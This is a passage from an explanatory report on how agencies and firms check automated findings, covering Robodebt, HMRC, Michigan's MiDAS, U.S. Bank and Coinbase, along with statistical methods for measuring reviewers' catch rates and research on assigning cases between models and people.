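Australia's government went further and removed most of the officers' work from the process. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, it looked for welfare overpayments by comparing what recipients had told the benefits agency, Centrelink, with their tax records.

Centrelink had compared these records for years. A mismatch used to start an enquiry, in which an officer asked the person or their employer for payslips. The officer needed them because the tax office recorded annual income, while entitlement depended on income in each fortnight.

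Under Robodebt, Centrelink told people about the mismatch and left it to them to explain it, mostly online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find the payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, which produces a debt for benefits she was fully entitled to. The method gives the right answer only for people whose income hardly changes all year, which is rarely true of those who claim benefits for part of it.

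In many cases, no officer looked at any evidence beyond the two figures that didn't match. The person accused had to challenge the debt, which could mean finding payslips from a job they had left five years before, while the department could let the debt stand with almost no effort.

The department had been carrying out about 20,000 of these reviews a year. At the scheme's height, it was starting about 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$751 million of it.

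The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging in this way. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and later refunded the money. It accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and in September 2025 agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

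### HM Revenue and Customs stopped checking payroll records

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit, which parents can lose if they move abroad. In 2025 it began using Home Office travel records to find parents who had left the country and apparently not come back. The government expected the work to save £350 million over five years.

HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 families. The Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, found that many of them had only been on holiday. The travel records were incomplete, particularly for people in Northern Ireland, who might fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin without passing a UK border check. Other parents had booked a flight and never taken it.

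HMRC already held pay records from employers that could have exposed many of these errors, since a parent still on a British payroll had probably not emigrated. HMRC reportedly checked these records during a trial of the scheme but dropped the check when it extended the scheme nationwide. Without that check, staff saw a departure with no return and nothing to contradict it. Payments stopped first, and parents then had to prove that they still lived in Britain.

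HMRC apologised and said it would go back to checking payroll records and give parents a month to reply before suspending their payments. The payroll check wouldn't have helped a parent who had no employer, but the month to reply would have. Thousands of the families turned out to be entitled to the money.

### Would more reviewers have helped?

Managers often blame weak checks on heavy caseloads. One way to test this is to ask whether reviewers would have checked more carefully with half as many cases.

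Immigration officials with shorter queues would probably have rejected a few more of IPIC's recommendations, because they could more easily have spared the ten minutes of typing that a rejection required. Caseload and IPIC's design both discouraged rejection, so the Home Office could ease the problem by changing either.

If STAT's account is right, a lighter caseload would have done little to help naviHealth's coordinators. They might have had more time to talk to patients and their families, but a coordinator with ten patients can miss a 1% target as easily as one with 50. A Cigna doctor with half as many PxDx claims would still have seen a batch of denials on the screen and no medical records.

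HMRC's case is less clear. Looking up tens of thousands of payroll records takes time, and a larger team might have kept the check. But the records were HMRC's own, and consulting them would have been much less work than handling thousands of complaints from parents. HMRC also didn't have to suspend payments faster than its staff could check them.

In Australia, the government created the caseload because ministers wanted the savings, which they had put at more than A$1 billion when they announced the scheme. Handling 50 times as many reviews with proper enquiries would have required roughly 50 times the staff, so the scheme was possible only if most of the enquiries were dropped.

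Cigna's documents come closest to showing what the missing review would have cost. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time it paid every claim for the test without looking at the file, so its doctors had no backlog of these claims. Officials estimated that listing the test would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Even at $200 each, reviewing the new denials would have cost about $3.6 million, so Cigna could save money on them only if its doctors didn't read the files.

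## Measuring whether review catches wrong findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without any staff involvement. The agency later re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer had issued alone and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had also played some part. By May 2017 it had re-examined 14,454 of those and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

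The findings that staff had handled were wrong about half as often, but the figures would look the same whether staff had caught half of the computer's mistakes, nearly all of them, or none.

### The number Michigan's figures leave out

Suppose that 93.5% of the findings staff received were wrong, the same rate as for findings the computer issued alone, and that staff confirmed every correct one. The agency upheld 7,582 of the staff's findings when it re-examined them. If those were the correct 6.5%, staff would have received about 116,000 findings and rejected about 102,000 of them before anyone was accused, catching about 94% of the wrong ones.

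If staff received easier cases, of which only 47.5% were wrong, they would reject nothing and their catch rate would be zero.

| Share wrong before staff saw them | Findings staff received | Findings staff rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.5% | about 116,000 | about 102,000 | 94% |
| 70% | about 25,300 | about 10,800 | 61% |
| 47.5% | 14,454 | 0 | 0% |

The number of findings that staff rejected would answer this question, but the agency's totals cover only people it had penalised for fraud. In the first row, staff reject more findings than the agency issued in the whole period. This is possible, though it may seem unlikely, because matching wage records against benefit claims produces many flags that lead to no action.

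The final totals have the same gap. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of the other 22,589, which the computer had referred to an investigator. If both groups had started with the same share of wrong findings, investigators would have caught 86% of the wrong ones referred to them.

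The two groups probably had different shares of wrong findings before any review. When a claimant didn't return a questionnaire, MiDAS treated that as proof of intentional fraud. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automatically decided fraud cases it examined were decided for this reason, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The people who re-examined the cases later overturned every finding based on a failure to respond. If these findings made up a larger share of the computer-only group, that group would have had a higher reversal rate even if the investigators had caught no errors.

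Staff involvement didn't always mean that someone had weighed the evidence either. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency had described these cases as including "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant". But the court found that staff could decide a case with the same "logic trees" as the computer, fixed sequences of if-then rules. An investigator who followed them correctly would have reached the same answer as the computer.

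### What Michigan counted as wrong

The agency had reversed 6,872 findings by May 2017. By its own account, in 72% of these cases it had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with annual income. The Department of Labor later disallowed this method. The agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. It therefore reversed some findings because it could no longer prove them, and these may still have been true.

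In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. The agency found no overpayment in 5%, and the appeals tribunal had sent back the remaining 0.5%.

We learn more about review from these reasons than from the 47.5%. An investigator who averaged wages was applying the agency's own method, so doubling her time per case wouldn't have led her to reject the finding. More time might have helped with the 15%, about 1,000 cases, if investigators had used it to reach the claimants.

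A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The fraud findings were still serious errors, because they added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. An agency that measures review has to decide whether a finding that gets the debt right but wrongly alleges fraud counts as one error, and apply the same rule every year.

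### Agreement rates, minutes and mouse clicks

Most agencies already have some figures on their reviewers because the case software logs them automatically. The most common is the agreement rate, but a high rate on its own, such as the 95% for Spain's VioGén scores, could result from either a good system or careless review.

Agreement rates are more useful when software assigns findings to investigators at random. If one investigator rejects 12% of her findings and a colleague rejects 2%, and each has reviewed a few hundred, they can't be applying the same standard. A manager can't tell from the gap which of them is right, but can use it to decide whose cases to re-examine first. A reviewer who knows that her manager watches for outliers can hide such a gap by rejecting about as many findings as everybody else.

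Time per case can show that a review was too short, but not that the investigator checked the finding. An average of 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, rules out a proper check of most claims. An average of 30 minutes may include time when the file was open but the investigator was doing something else. If managers reward longer reviews, investigators will probably keep files open longer without checking them more carefully.

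The share of files that reviewers open has similar problems, as MiDAS shows. When a case moved from one stage to the next, its log recorded the name of the staff member who had moved it, or the word "batch" if the computer had. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the same federal court explained that the log could establish human involvement only if somebody had edited the file. An investigator who clicked a button to record that no reply had come would appear in the log, but one who read every page and changed nothing would not.

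Lawyers later argued over what those names meant. Hyon Pak, one of the plaintiffs, had answered three fraud questionnaires in 2012 but not two later ones, which he apparently took for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee entered his old answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases. About four hours later, their status changed from awaiting a decision to closed under the name "batch". One employee testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had decided the claims herself.

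The agency's own counts varied just as widely. It estimated that about 14.8% of its fraud determinations might have been automatic, but in its final totals it attributed 64% of the re-examined findings to the computer. The two figures are presumably based on different definitions.

A more informative log would record what the reviewer consulted outside the system's own data and what she found. If the file contains an employer's reply listing weekly wages, an auditor can compare those wages with the decision. Such a reply is harder to fake than a record that the file was opened, though a reviewer can still obtain the right evidence and misread it.

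### Few people appeal, even when the finding is wrong

An appeal puts the finding before someone outside the agency, often with evidence the agency never had. Appeals are also easy to count. They resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud findings from the period, about 7% of the total.

The agency later reversed about 44,000 (70%) of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, so the lack of an appeal was poor evidence that a finding was correct. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have exposed only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

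Many people didn't know about the accusation, so they didn't appeal. MiDAS looked back as far as six years, so it often sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming and had no reason to check their online accounts. The emails that told them to log in didn't mention fraud. When the post office returned a letter, the system kept sending mail to the same address. Many claimants found out only after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed.

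Lawsuits reached even fewer people. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 of those falsely accused. The re-examined cases involved almost 50,000 people.

The success rate of appeals is also hard to interpret. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a state audit found that judges had affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%. The 92% is higher than the 70% among people who didn't appeal, as one would expect if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But a judge who sends a case back hasn't decided that the finding was wrong, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

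Judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all appeals in the year to September 2016. The agency pointed out that people often bring facts to a hearing that it hadn't seen. A successful appeal may therefore mean that the reviewer never asked for them, or that she asked and the claimant didn't reply.

The judges' reasons were more useful than their totals. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a republished Detroit Free Press article, describes an April 2014 decision in the case of Robert Kester, a landscaping worker. He had correctly reported quitting his job, but MiDAS accused him of fraud, and the judge blamed a glitch in the new system. In January 2015, another judge found that MiDAS couldn't read faxed documents that staff had scanned into a separate system.

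The agency kept using the computer to decide fraud cases until August 2015, more than 15 months after the Kester decision. A single reversal can expose a fault that affects thousands of other people, but only if somebody at the agency reads the judgment and looks for similar cases.

### Re-examining a random sample

An experienced investigator takes a random sample of findings that reviewers have already decided, which includes cases where the person never appealed. She investigates each one from scratch, without seeing the first decision, and contacts the employer and the claimant. To measure the share of wrong findings that reviewers catch, she has to re-examine rejected findings as well as confirmed ones.

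Suppose reviewers confirmed 9,500 of 10,000 findings and rejected 500. The agency re-examines 300 of the confirmed findings and discovers that 15 of them, or 5%, were wrong. It also re-examines 100 of the rejected ones and concludes that 80 were rightly rejected. Scaled up, that gives

wrong findings confirmed = 5% × 9,500 = 475

wrong findings rejected = 80% × 500 = 400

catch rate = 400 / (400 + 475) = 46%

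These reviewers miss more than half of the wrong findings, although their agreement rate is 95% and 95% of the findings they confirm are correct. They also reject about 100 correct findings.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 errors among the 300 confirmed findings. The true share of errors could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, which puts the catch rate between about 35% and 60%. A manager can still conclude from that range that review needs attention.

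If the sample contains no errors, that doesn't mean there are none. When a share q of the confirmed findings is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

After 30 cases with no errors, the error rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%. So even after 300 such cases, an agency that confirms 50,000 findings a year could be wrongly accusing up to 500 people a year.

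These measurements are valid only if the sample is random. Michigan's first 22,427 cases were not a random sample, and the reversal rate for computer-only findings fell from 93% in that batch to 85% in the final total. If that total includes the whole first batch, the rate among the remaining computer-only cases was only about 74%.

Re-examination also can't find an error that the second investigator repeats. Before the Department of Labor objected to averaged wages, a Michigan investigator working from scratch could have averaged them again and judged the finding correct. Some of the sample should therefore go to someone outside the agency, preferably a lawyer who checks the agency's rules against the law.

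### Estimating errors that two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can check the same findings independently. Suppose one catches 40 errors and the other 35, with 28 on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different errors. The overlap can be used to estimate how many errors both missed.

The second reviewer caught 28 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 70%. If she catches 70% of all errors, her 35 must be 70% of the total, so the total is 50:

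estimated errors = (40 × 35) / 28 = 50

About three errors therefore escaped both reviewers. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second to catch than other errors. That is rarely true of automated findings. If both reviewers have seen the machine's conclusion, it may lead them to miss the same mistakes. Their lists will then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low.

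The shortfall can be large. Suppose the findings contain 100 errors, of which 50 are visible in the file and 50 can be found only by calling the employer. Two reviewers who read the file but don't call could produce exactly the numbers above. The formula would put the total at 50, and they would believe they had missed three errors when they had missed 53.

The estimate is more reliable if the second reviewer makes a blind first judgement and uses different evidence from the first. Even then, it is best treated as a minimum, because a few errors that everyone can easily spot will lower it. It also assumes that every error on the lists is real, so an agency should settle disputed errors before calculating it.

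### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have tested baggage screeners with seeded cases for decades. A screener may almost never see a real bomb, so her ordinary work can't show whether she would notice one. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows her whether the item was projected. If it was, she has to check the bag again without the projected image.

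A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats she detects, and it corresponds to the catch rate for automated findings. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how well this works in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted threats into 2.9% of the bags.

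Buser and colleagues first measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between screeners. The rest comes from luck, such as one screener getting more difficult images than another. After about 100 projected threats per screener, reliability reached 0.7, which is high enough for a first indication of who needs attention. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

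They found that reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula from psychology predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Starting from 0.7 at 100 threats, a score needs about 170 threats to reach 0.8 and almost 390 to reach 0.9.

They also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates on projected threats did better in 1,184 of these tests. This result matters most to anyone who wants to copy the method, because it shows that a screener's hit rate on fake threats is some indication of how well they detect real ones. Earlier evidence was weaker. Buser and colleagues report that a previous study found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

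The figure of 100 applies only when the images are difficult enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. If nearly all screeners catch nearly everything, the remaining differences between them are mostly due to chance.

Planted test items also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 airport screeners rate images from a sample of 600. The screeners saw visible flaws or an implausible arrangement in 34% of the images, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener may learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons, which would raise her score even as she missed real threats.

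Seeding can also measure the effect of workload. CASRA (2024), a Swiss security research centre, describes a field study of how task load and time on task affected detection, based on 669,168 decisions on projected threats by 1,706 screeners. A benefit agency could similarly compare detection in busy and quiet weeks, since the seeded cases would be equally hard in both.

### Seeding an investigator's queue

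The evidence on threat images comes from working professionals, but their task is very different from an investigator's. Screeners have everything they need on the screen and decide within seconds, while investigators have to call people, which they can't do when the claimant was invented for a test.

Staff can test review by adding old cases to an investigator's caseload, choosing ones in which an appeal or a thorough re-examination has established the right answer. They change the names and dates, and a colleague plays the employer when the investigator calls. Without someone in that role, the case would test only how carefully she reads the file. The software must also stop each test case before it leads to a notice or a debt.

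Some of the seeded findings should be correct, to show how often reviewers reject correct findings. Projected threats don't measure how often screeners stop a harmless bag, which is the equivalent error.

Even a hundred seeded cases give a fairly imprecise answer. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 wrong findings, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 61% and 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

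Ranking individual investigators is therefore risky. If ten equally good investigators with a 70% catch rate each received 100 seeded cases, the best and worst scores would typically be about 14 points apart by luck alone. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, an investigator with 60 findings a week would also need more than a year to see 100 seeded cases. If she does 15 full checks a week, she would need more than four years.

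A team of ten that receives 600 findings a week would see 100 seeded cases in about six weeks. Reviewing those cases at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours of the team's time. Measuring the team is therefore practical even where measuring each person isn't, and it is probably fairer, since team members share the same software, rules and deadlines.

The seeded catch rate can also be used with the ordinary override rate to estimate how many of the system's findings are wrong. If reviewers never reject a correct finding, the share that are wrong is the override rate divided by the catch rate. With an override rate of 4% and a seeded catch rate of 70%, about 5.7% of the system's findings are wrong, as are about 1.8% of the findings that reviewers confirm. Given the margin of error in the catch rate, the second figure is between 1.1% and 2.7%.

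Seeding cases only works if reviewers treat them like real ones. A reviewer who recognises a seeded case will check it more carefully, so the test is more likely to overstate how well the team catches errors than to understate it. Telling reviewers the right answer straight away, as airports do, may keep them alert, but it also helps them learn to recognise seeded cases. An agency can reduce the problem by replacing its seeded cases regularly and comparing the results with those from re-examining a random sample of real cases.

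### The figures an agency should keep

An agency can find out whether its reviewers are catching errors by recording only a few numbers, but it has to start before anything goes wrong.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Findings received each week, by type, and how the agency chose which ones to send to a reviewer | Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones, and similar cases with each other |
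| Findings that reviewers confirmed, changed, rejected or never reached, and what happened to the last group | Calculating the override rate and counting people whom the default outcome affected |
| Any outside source the reviewer consulted, and what it showed | Separating a check from an opened file |
| The rule behind each decision | Finding everyone affected if the rule turns out to be unlawful |
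| Results of random re-examination, separately for confirmed and rejected findings | Estimating precision and the catch rate on real cases |
| Results on seeded cases, separately for wrong and correct findings | Tracking the catch rate on cases of constant difficulty |
| Undelivered notices, appeals, outcomes and the judges' reasons | Spotting faults that affect many people, and people who never heard of the accusation |

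An agency that can't do all of this should at least record every rejected finding and re-examine 300 randomly chosen confirmed findings a year. At two hours each, the sample would take 600 hours, or about 20 weeks of one investigator's time.

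## Matching the number of findings to the reviewers available

An agency that measures its reviewers may find that they miss errors because they have too little time. At the invented agency described earlier, ten investigators receive 600 findings a week and can fully check 150. The agency can raise the threshold at which its software issues a finding, rank the findings to decide which to check first, hire more investigators, or stop issuing findings when the queue is full.

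| Control | What happens to the 450 findings nobody has time to check fully | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | The software doesn't issue the weaker ones | Whoever pays for the fraud and error it misses |
| Rank the findings | The ones at the bottom take effect or lapse | People with wrong findings if they take effect, and whoever pays for missed fraud if they lapse |
| Add staff | Investigators check them | The organisation, and through it taxpayers or customers |
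| Stop when the queue is full | The software doesn't issue the ones that come up late | Whoever pays for missed fraud and error |

Missed errors usually harm taxpayers, policyholders or victims of crime. They can also harm the person the software would have flagged, as happened to carers whose debts grew while nobody looked at the alerts.

Fully checking all 600 findings would take 30 more investigators. If each two-hour check costs £60, as assumed earlier, the extra 450 checks would cost £27,000 a week. Compared with confirming those findings unread, the checks would spare about 68 people a wrong decision, at about £400 per person. That is worth the money if a wrong finding costs someone £2,000. But the agency's budget covers only the cost of the checks, so a manager trying to stay within it may not think they are worth the money.

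Flagging cases only until the queue is full is simple, and it adjusts by itself when investigators are off sick. But it makes the outcome depend on timing. If the queue fills on Wednesday, a claimant whose records looked slightly odd on Monday is investigated, while one with much stronger evidence against him on Thursday is not.

### Which 150 findings to check

Brief checks on all 600 findings, as calculated earlier, leave 96 of the 120 wrong ones standing. If the investigators instead fully check some findings and confirm the rest unread, the result depends on w, the number of wrong findings among those they check. A full check catches 75% of them, so

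wrong findings that take effect = 120 − 0.75 × w

Reviewing 150 findings chosen at random would cover 30 of the 120 wrong ones and leave about 98 uncorrected. If a ranking put 75 of the wrong findings among the 150, about 64 would remain. A perfect ranking would include all 120 and leave 30, the same number as if 40 investigators checked every finding.

Agencies often rank by risk score, starting with the claimants who look most suspicious. If the score is any good, those findings are the most likely to be correct, so checking them first finds fewer errors than choosing at random. Suppose only 15 of the 150 highest-scoring findings are wrong:

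| The 150 findings checked | Wrong findings that take effect if the rest are confirmed | Wrong findings that take effect if the rest lapse | Correct findings that take effect if the rest lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most doubtful (75 wrong) | about 64 | about 19 | 75 |
| Random (30 wrong) | about 98 | about 8 | 120 |
| Strongest (15 wrong) | about 109 | about 4 | 135 |

Investigators should start with the doubtful findings if unchecked ones take effect, but with the strongest if unchecked ones lapse. DWP picked the most promising Carer's Allowance alerts, which made sense because the others lapsed.

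What happens to the unchecked findings matters even more than the ranking. If reviewers check a random 150, letting the other 450 lapse instead of confirming them unread reduces the wrong findings that take effect from about 98 to 8, but it also abandons 360 correct ones. If each wrong finding costs a claimant £2,000, confirming the 450 unread does £180,000 of harm to 90 people, so the 360 correct findings would have to be worth more than £500 each to justify confirming them all. An agency could therefore reasonably set different defaults for different findings, though an accusation of fraud would need a very high value, or very high precision, to take effect unread.

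To find the doubtful cases, an agency needs to know which kinds of finding have been wrong before. Michigan's re-examinations overturned every fraud finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply, and many that rested on averaged wages. A ranking based on those results would have put such cases at the top. Investigators would also need to check some low-ranked findings, because errors there would otherwise go unnoticed. If they used 15 of their 150 weekly checks on a random sample of low-ranked findings, they would have examined 300 after 20 weeks.

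### U.S. Bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle

Banks in the United States must report transactions they suspect involve crime. Software flags unusual activity, but the bank files a suspicious activity report only after an investigator has looked into the alert and the suspicion holds up. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

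U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number its staff could investigate. In February 2018, US authorities announced $613 million in penalties against the bank and its parent company, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The penalties also covered other failings, including unmonitored Western Union transfers and late reports about a payday lender, so they don't show what the alert limits alone would have cost.

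One of the bank's monitoring tools scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of investigating everything above a certain score. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. Its usual reason was that investigators should focus on alerts from a separate set of 22 rules, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. The bank's parent company accepted these facts in a statement that forms part of its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

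For much of this time the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013 its software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, though that count may include some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

Below-threshold testing gave the bank a good way to find out what it was missing. Staff took a sample of alerts that fell just short of the limit, investigated them as if they had qualified, and counted how many led to a suspicious activity report. By October 2009, 17 of the 47 alerts tested that year had led to a report (36%, which an internal memo misstates as 26%). In November 2011, the employee who ran the testing reported rates of 30% to 80% for four rules over the previous year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the average at 50%.

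Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators for the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers in question would eventually cross the threshold anyway. This claim came from an analysis of a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so.

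A suspicious activity report records a suspicion, so these percentages don't measure how many customers had committed crimes. They also cover only alerts close to the limit. After removing its limits, the bank re-ran six months of transactions, including the Western Union transfers. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports covering $719 million, or about one report for every 11 alerts. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, on $318 million of suspicious activity, to suppressed alerts. The re-run's yield was much lower than the percentages near the limit, which suggests that an organisation should test at several distances below its threshold before deciding how far to lower it.

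Replacing a cap with a threshold doesn't help if the number of staff still determines the threshold. When a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the fixed number of monthly alerts, employees chose a score threshold that would produce about 500 a month. The monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610.

Some of the bank's alert rules also couldn't flag an account that had triggered an alert within the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. In 2013 a limited review of three of these rules found that this seemingly harmless way to avoid duplicates had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts.

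The bank's main regulator had repeatedly warned that matching monitoring to staff size would get the bank into trouble, and the chief compliance officer hid the practice from the regulator. FinCEN later also took action against LaFontaine, an executive. The radio station KFGO quoted FinCEN's director as saying that subordinates and regulators had told LaFontaine the caps were "dangerous and ill-advised".

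The regulators expected the bank to set thresholds according to risk, test them, and employ enough people to investigate the resulting alerts. This does not require a bank to investigate every unusual transaction. By the time of the settlement, the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

### Coinbase cleared its backlog, then had to review much of it again

By the end of 2021, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency trading platform, had let more than 100,000 alerts pile up unreviewed. It had 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020. The company hired over a thousand outside contractors to "burn through" the backlog, and in April 2022 it told its regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), that it had cleared the backlog.

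Coinbase's own quality checks had found serious problems by March. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), an audit firm sampled alerts from three contracting firms that had together cleared about 73,000, and more than half of the sampled alerts failed the quality check. One firm had a 96% failure rate in a sample of 186 alerts of a particular type, and another had a 73% failure rate for one type. Coinbase decided to re-review about 52,000 alerts from these two firms.

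An alert can fail a quality check because the reviewer skipped a step, even if the reviewer was right to close it. But the department also found possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase had at first missed because of the backlog.

The order attributes the problem to training that Coinbase couldn't scale to so many people, poor attendance records and weak quality control. The number of alerts per person may not have been the problem. A backlog of 100,000 shared among a thousand people is 100 alerts each, which would take about seven weeks at two hours an alert, although new alerts kept coming in and the order doesn't state how much time the contractors had. New staff add capacity only once they can do a proper check, and until then they take up the time of the people who train and supervise them.

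Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on improving its compliance work. The order covers other failings too.

### Giving each case to the right person

An organisation can also use its investigators better by choosing who gets which case. In research on "learning to defer", software chooses whether to rely on a model's answer or send the case to a person. A simple system sends a person every case where the model's confidence is low. A learning-to-defer system also estimates whether the person is likely to do any better.

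Early methods for assigning cases ignored workload. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, these methods would send her every case. Ideally she would get only the hardest ones.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on each analyst's workload. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Their method starts with bank account applications that software has already flagged. One model estimates how likely each application is to be fraudulent. Another learns from the analysts' past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge each application correctly. This second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is all that most organisations have.

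A solver then takes a batch, such as one day's alerts, and assigns every case either to the first model or to an analyst. It chooses the assignment that maximises

the sum, over all cases, of P(correct | case, decision-maker)

while keeping to each analyst's limit. Suppose a senior analyst gets 90% of hard cases and 98% of easy ones right, a junior gets 60% and 95%, and each has time for one case. If an easy case comes in first and goes to the better analyst, the junior gets the hard one, and they can expect 1.58 correct decisions between them. The solver looks at both cases together, gives the hard one to the senior analyst, and raises the total to 1.85.

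Alves and colleagues also weighted mistakes by their cost. In their main setting, accepting a fraudulent application counted as much as rejecting about 18 honest ones. They used a public dataset of a million synthetic applications, based on anonymised real ones, and nine simulated analysts. Each analyst handled about a tenth of the flagged applications and the model handled the remaining tenth. With the lower of two alert rates, the errors cost:

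| Who decides | Cost of errors per 100 flagged applications (one missed fraud = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank rejects them all | 4.8 |
| The model alone | 4.6 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by an earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.6 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by the new method | 3.4 |

Alves and colleagues report that their method for assigning cases reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios. It was clearly the best method in five scenarios and did no better than random assignment in the other. Random assignment accounted for half of the improvement over the model alone.

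The simulated analysts never got tired or fell behind. Their chance of making a mistake depended on the application and the software's score, but not on how many cases they had handled or how long they had been in the job. Time per case and months of experience may change a real reviewer's accuracy. If a manager raises an investigator's limit from 15 cases a week to 60, her record at 15 is a poor guide to her accuracy at 60, but the solver would keep assigning cases as if nothing had changed.

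*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for testing these methods, has the same weakness. It uses synthetic analysts with limited caseloads because large collections of real decisions are expensive and hard to get. Real records have gaps too. A bank that declines a purchase doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent, and a benefit agency that confirms a finding may never hear that it was wrong. A model trained on such records can learn which reviewers agree with the agency rather than which are accurate.

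Alves and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' behaviour may change. They also warn that the best analyst could end up with all the hardest cases and then look worse than her colleagues in a performance review. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new data for retraining the system.

### When a longer queue makes review less worthwhile

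A fixed limit doesn't take account of how many cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the decision. Their system receives an answer from a language model along with a measure of the model's confidence, and either accepts the answer or sends it to human experts. It should ask for a review only when

cost of a wrong answer × chance that the answer is wrong > cost of one more review

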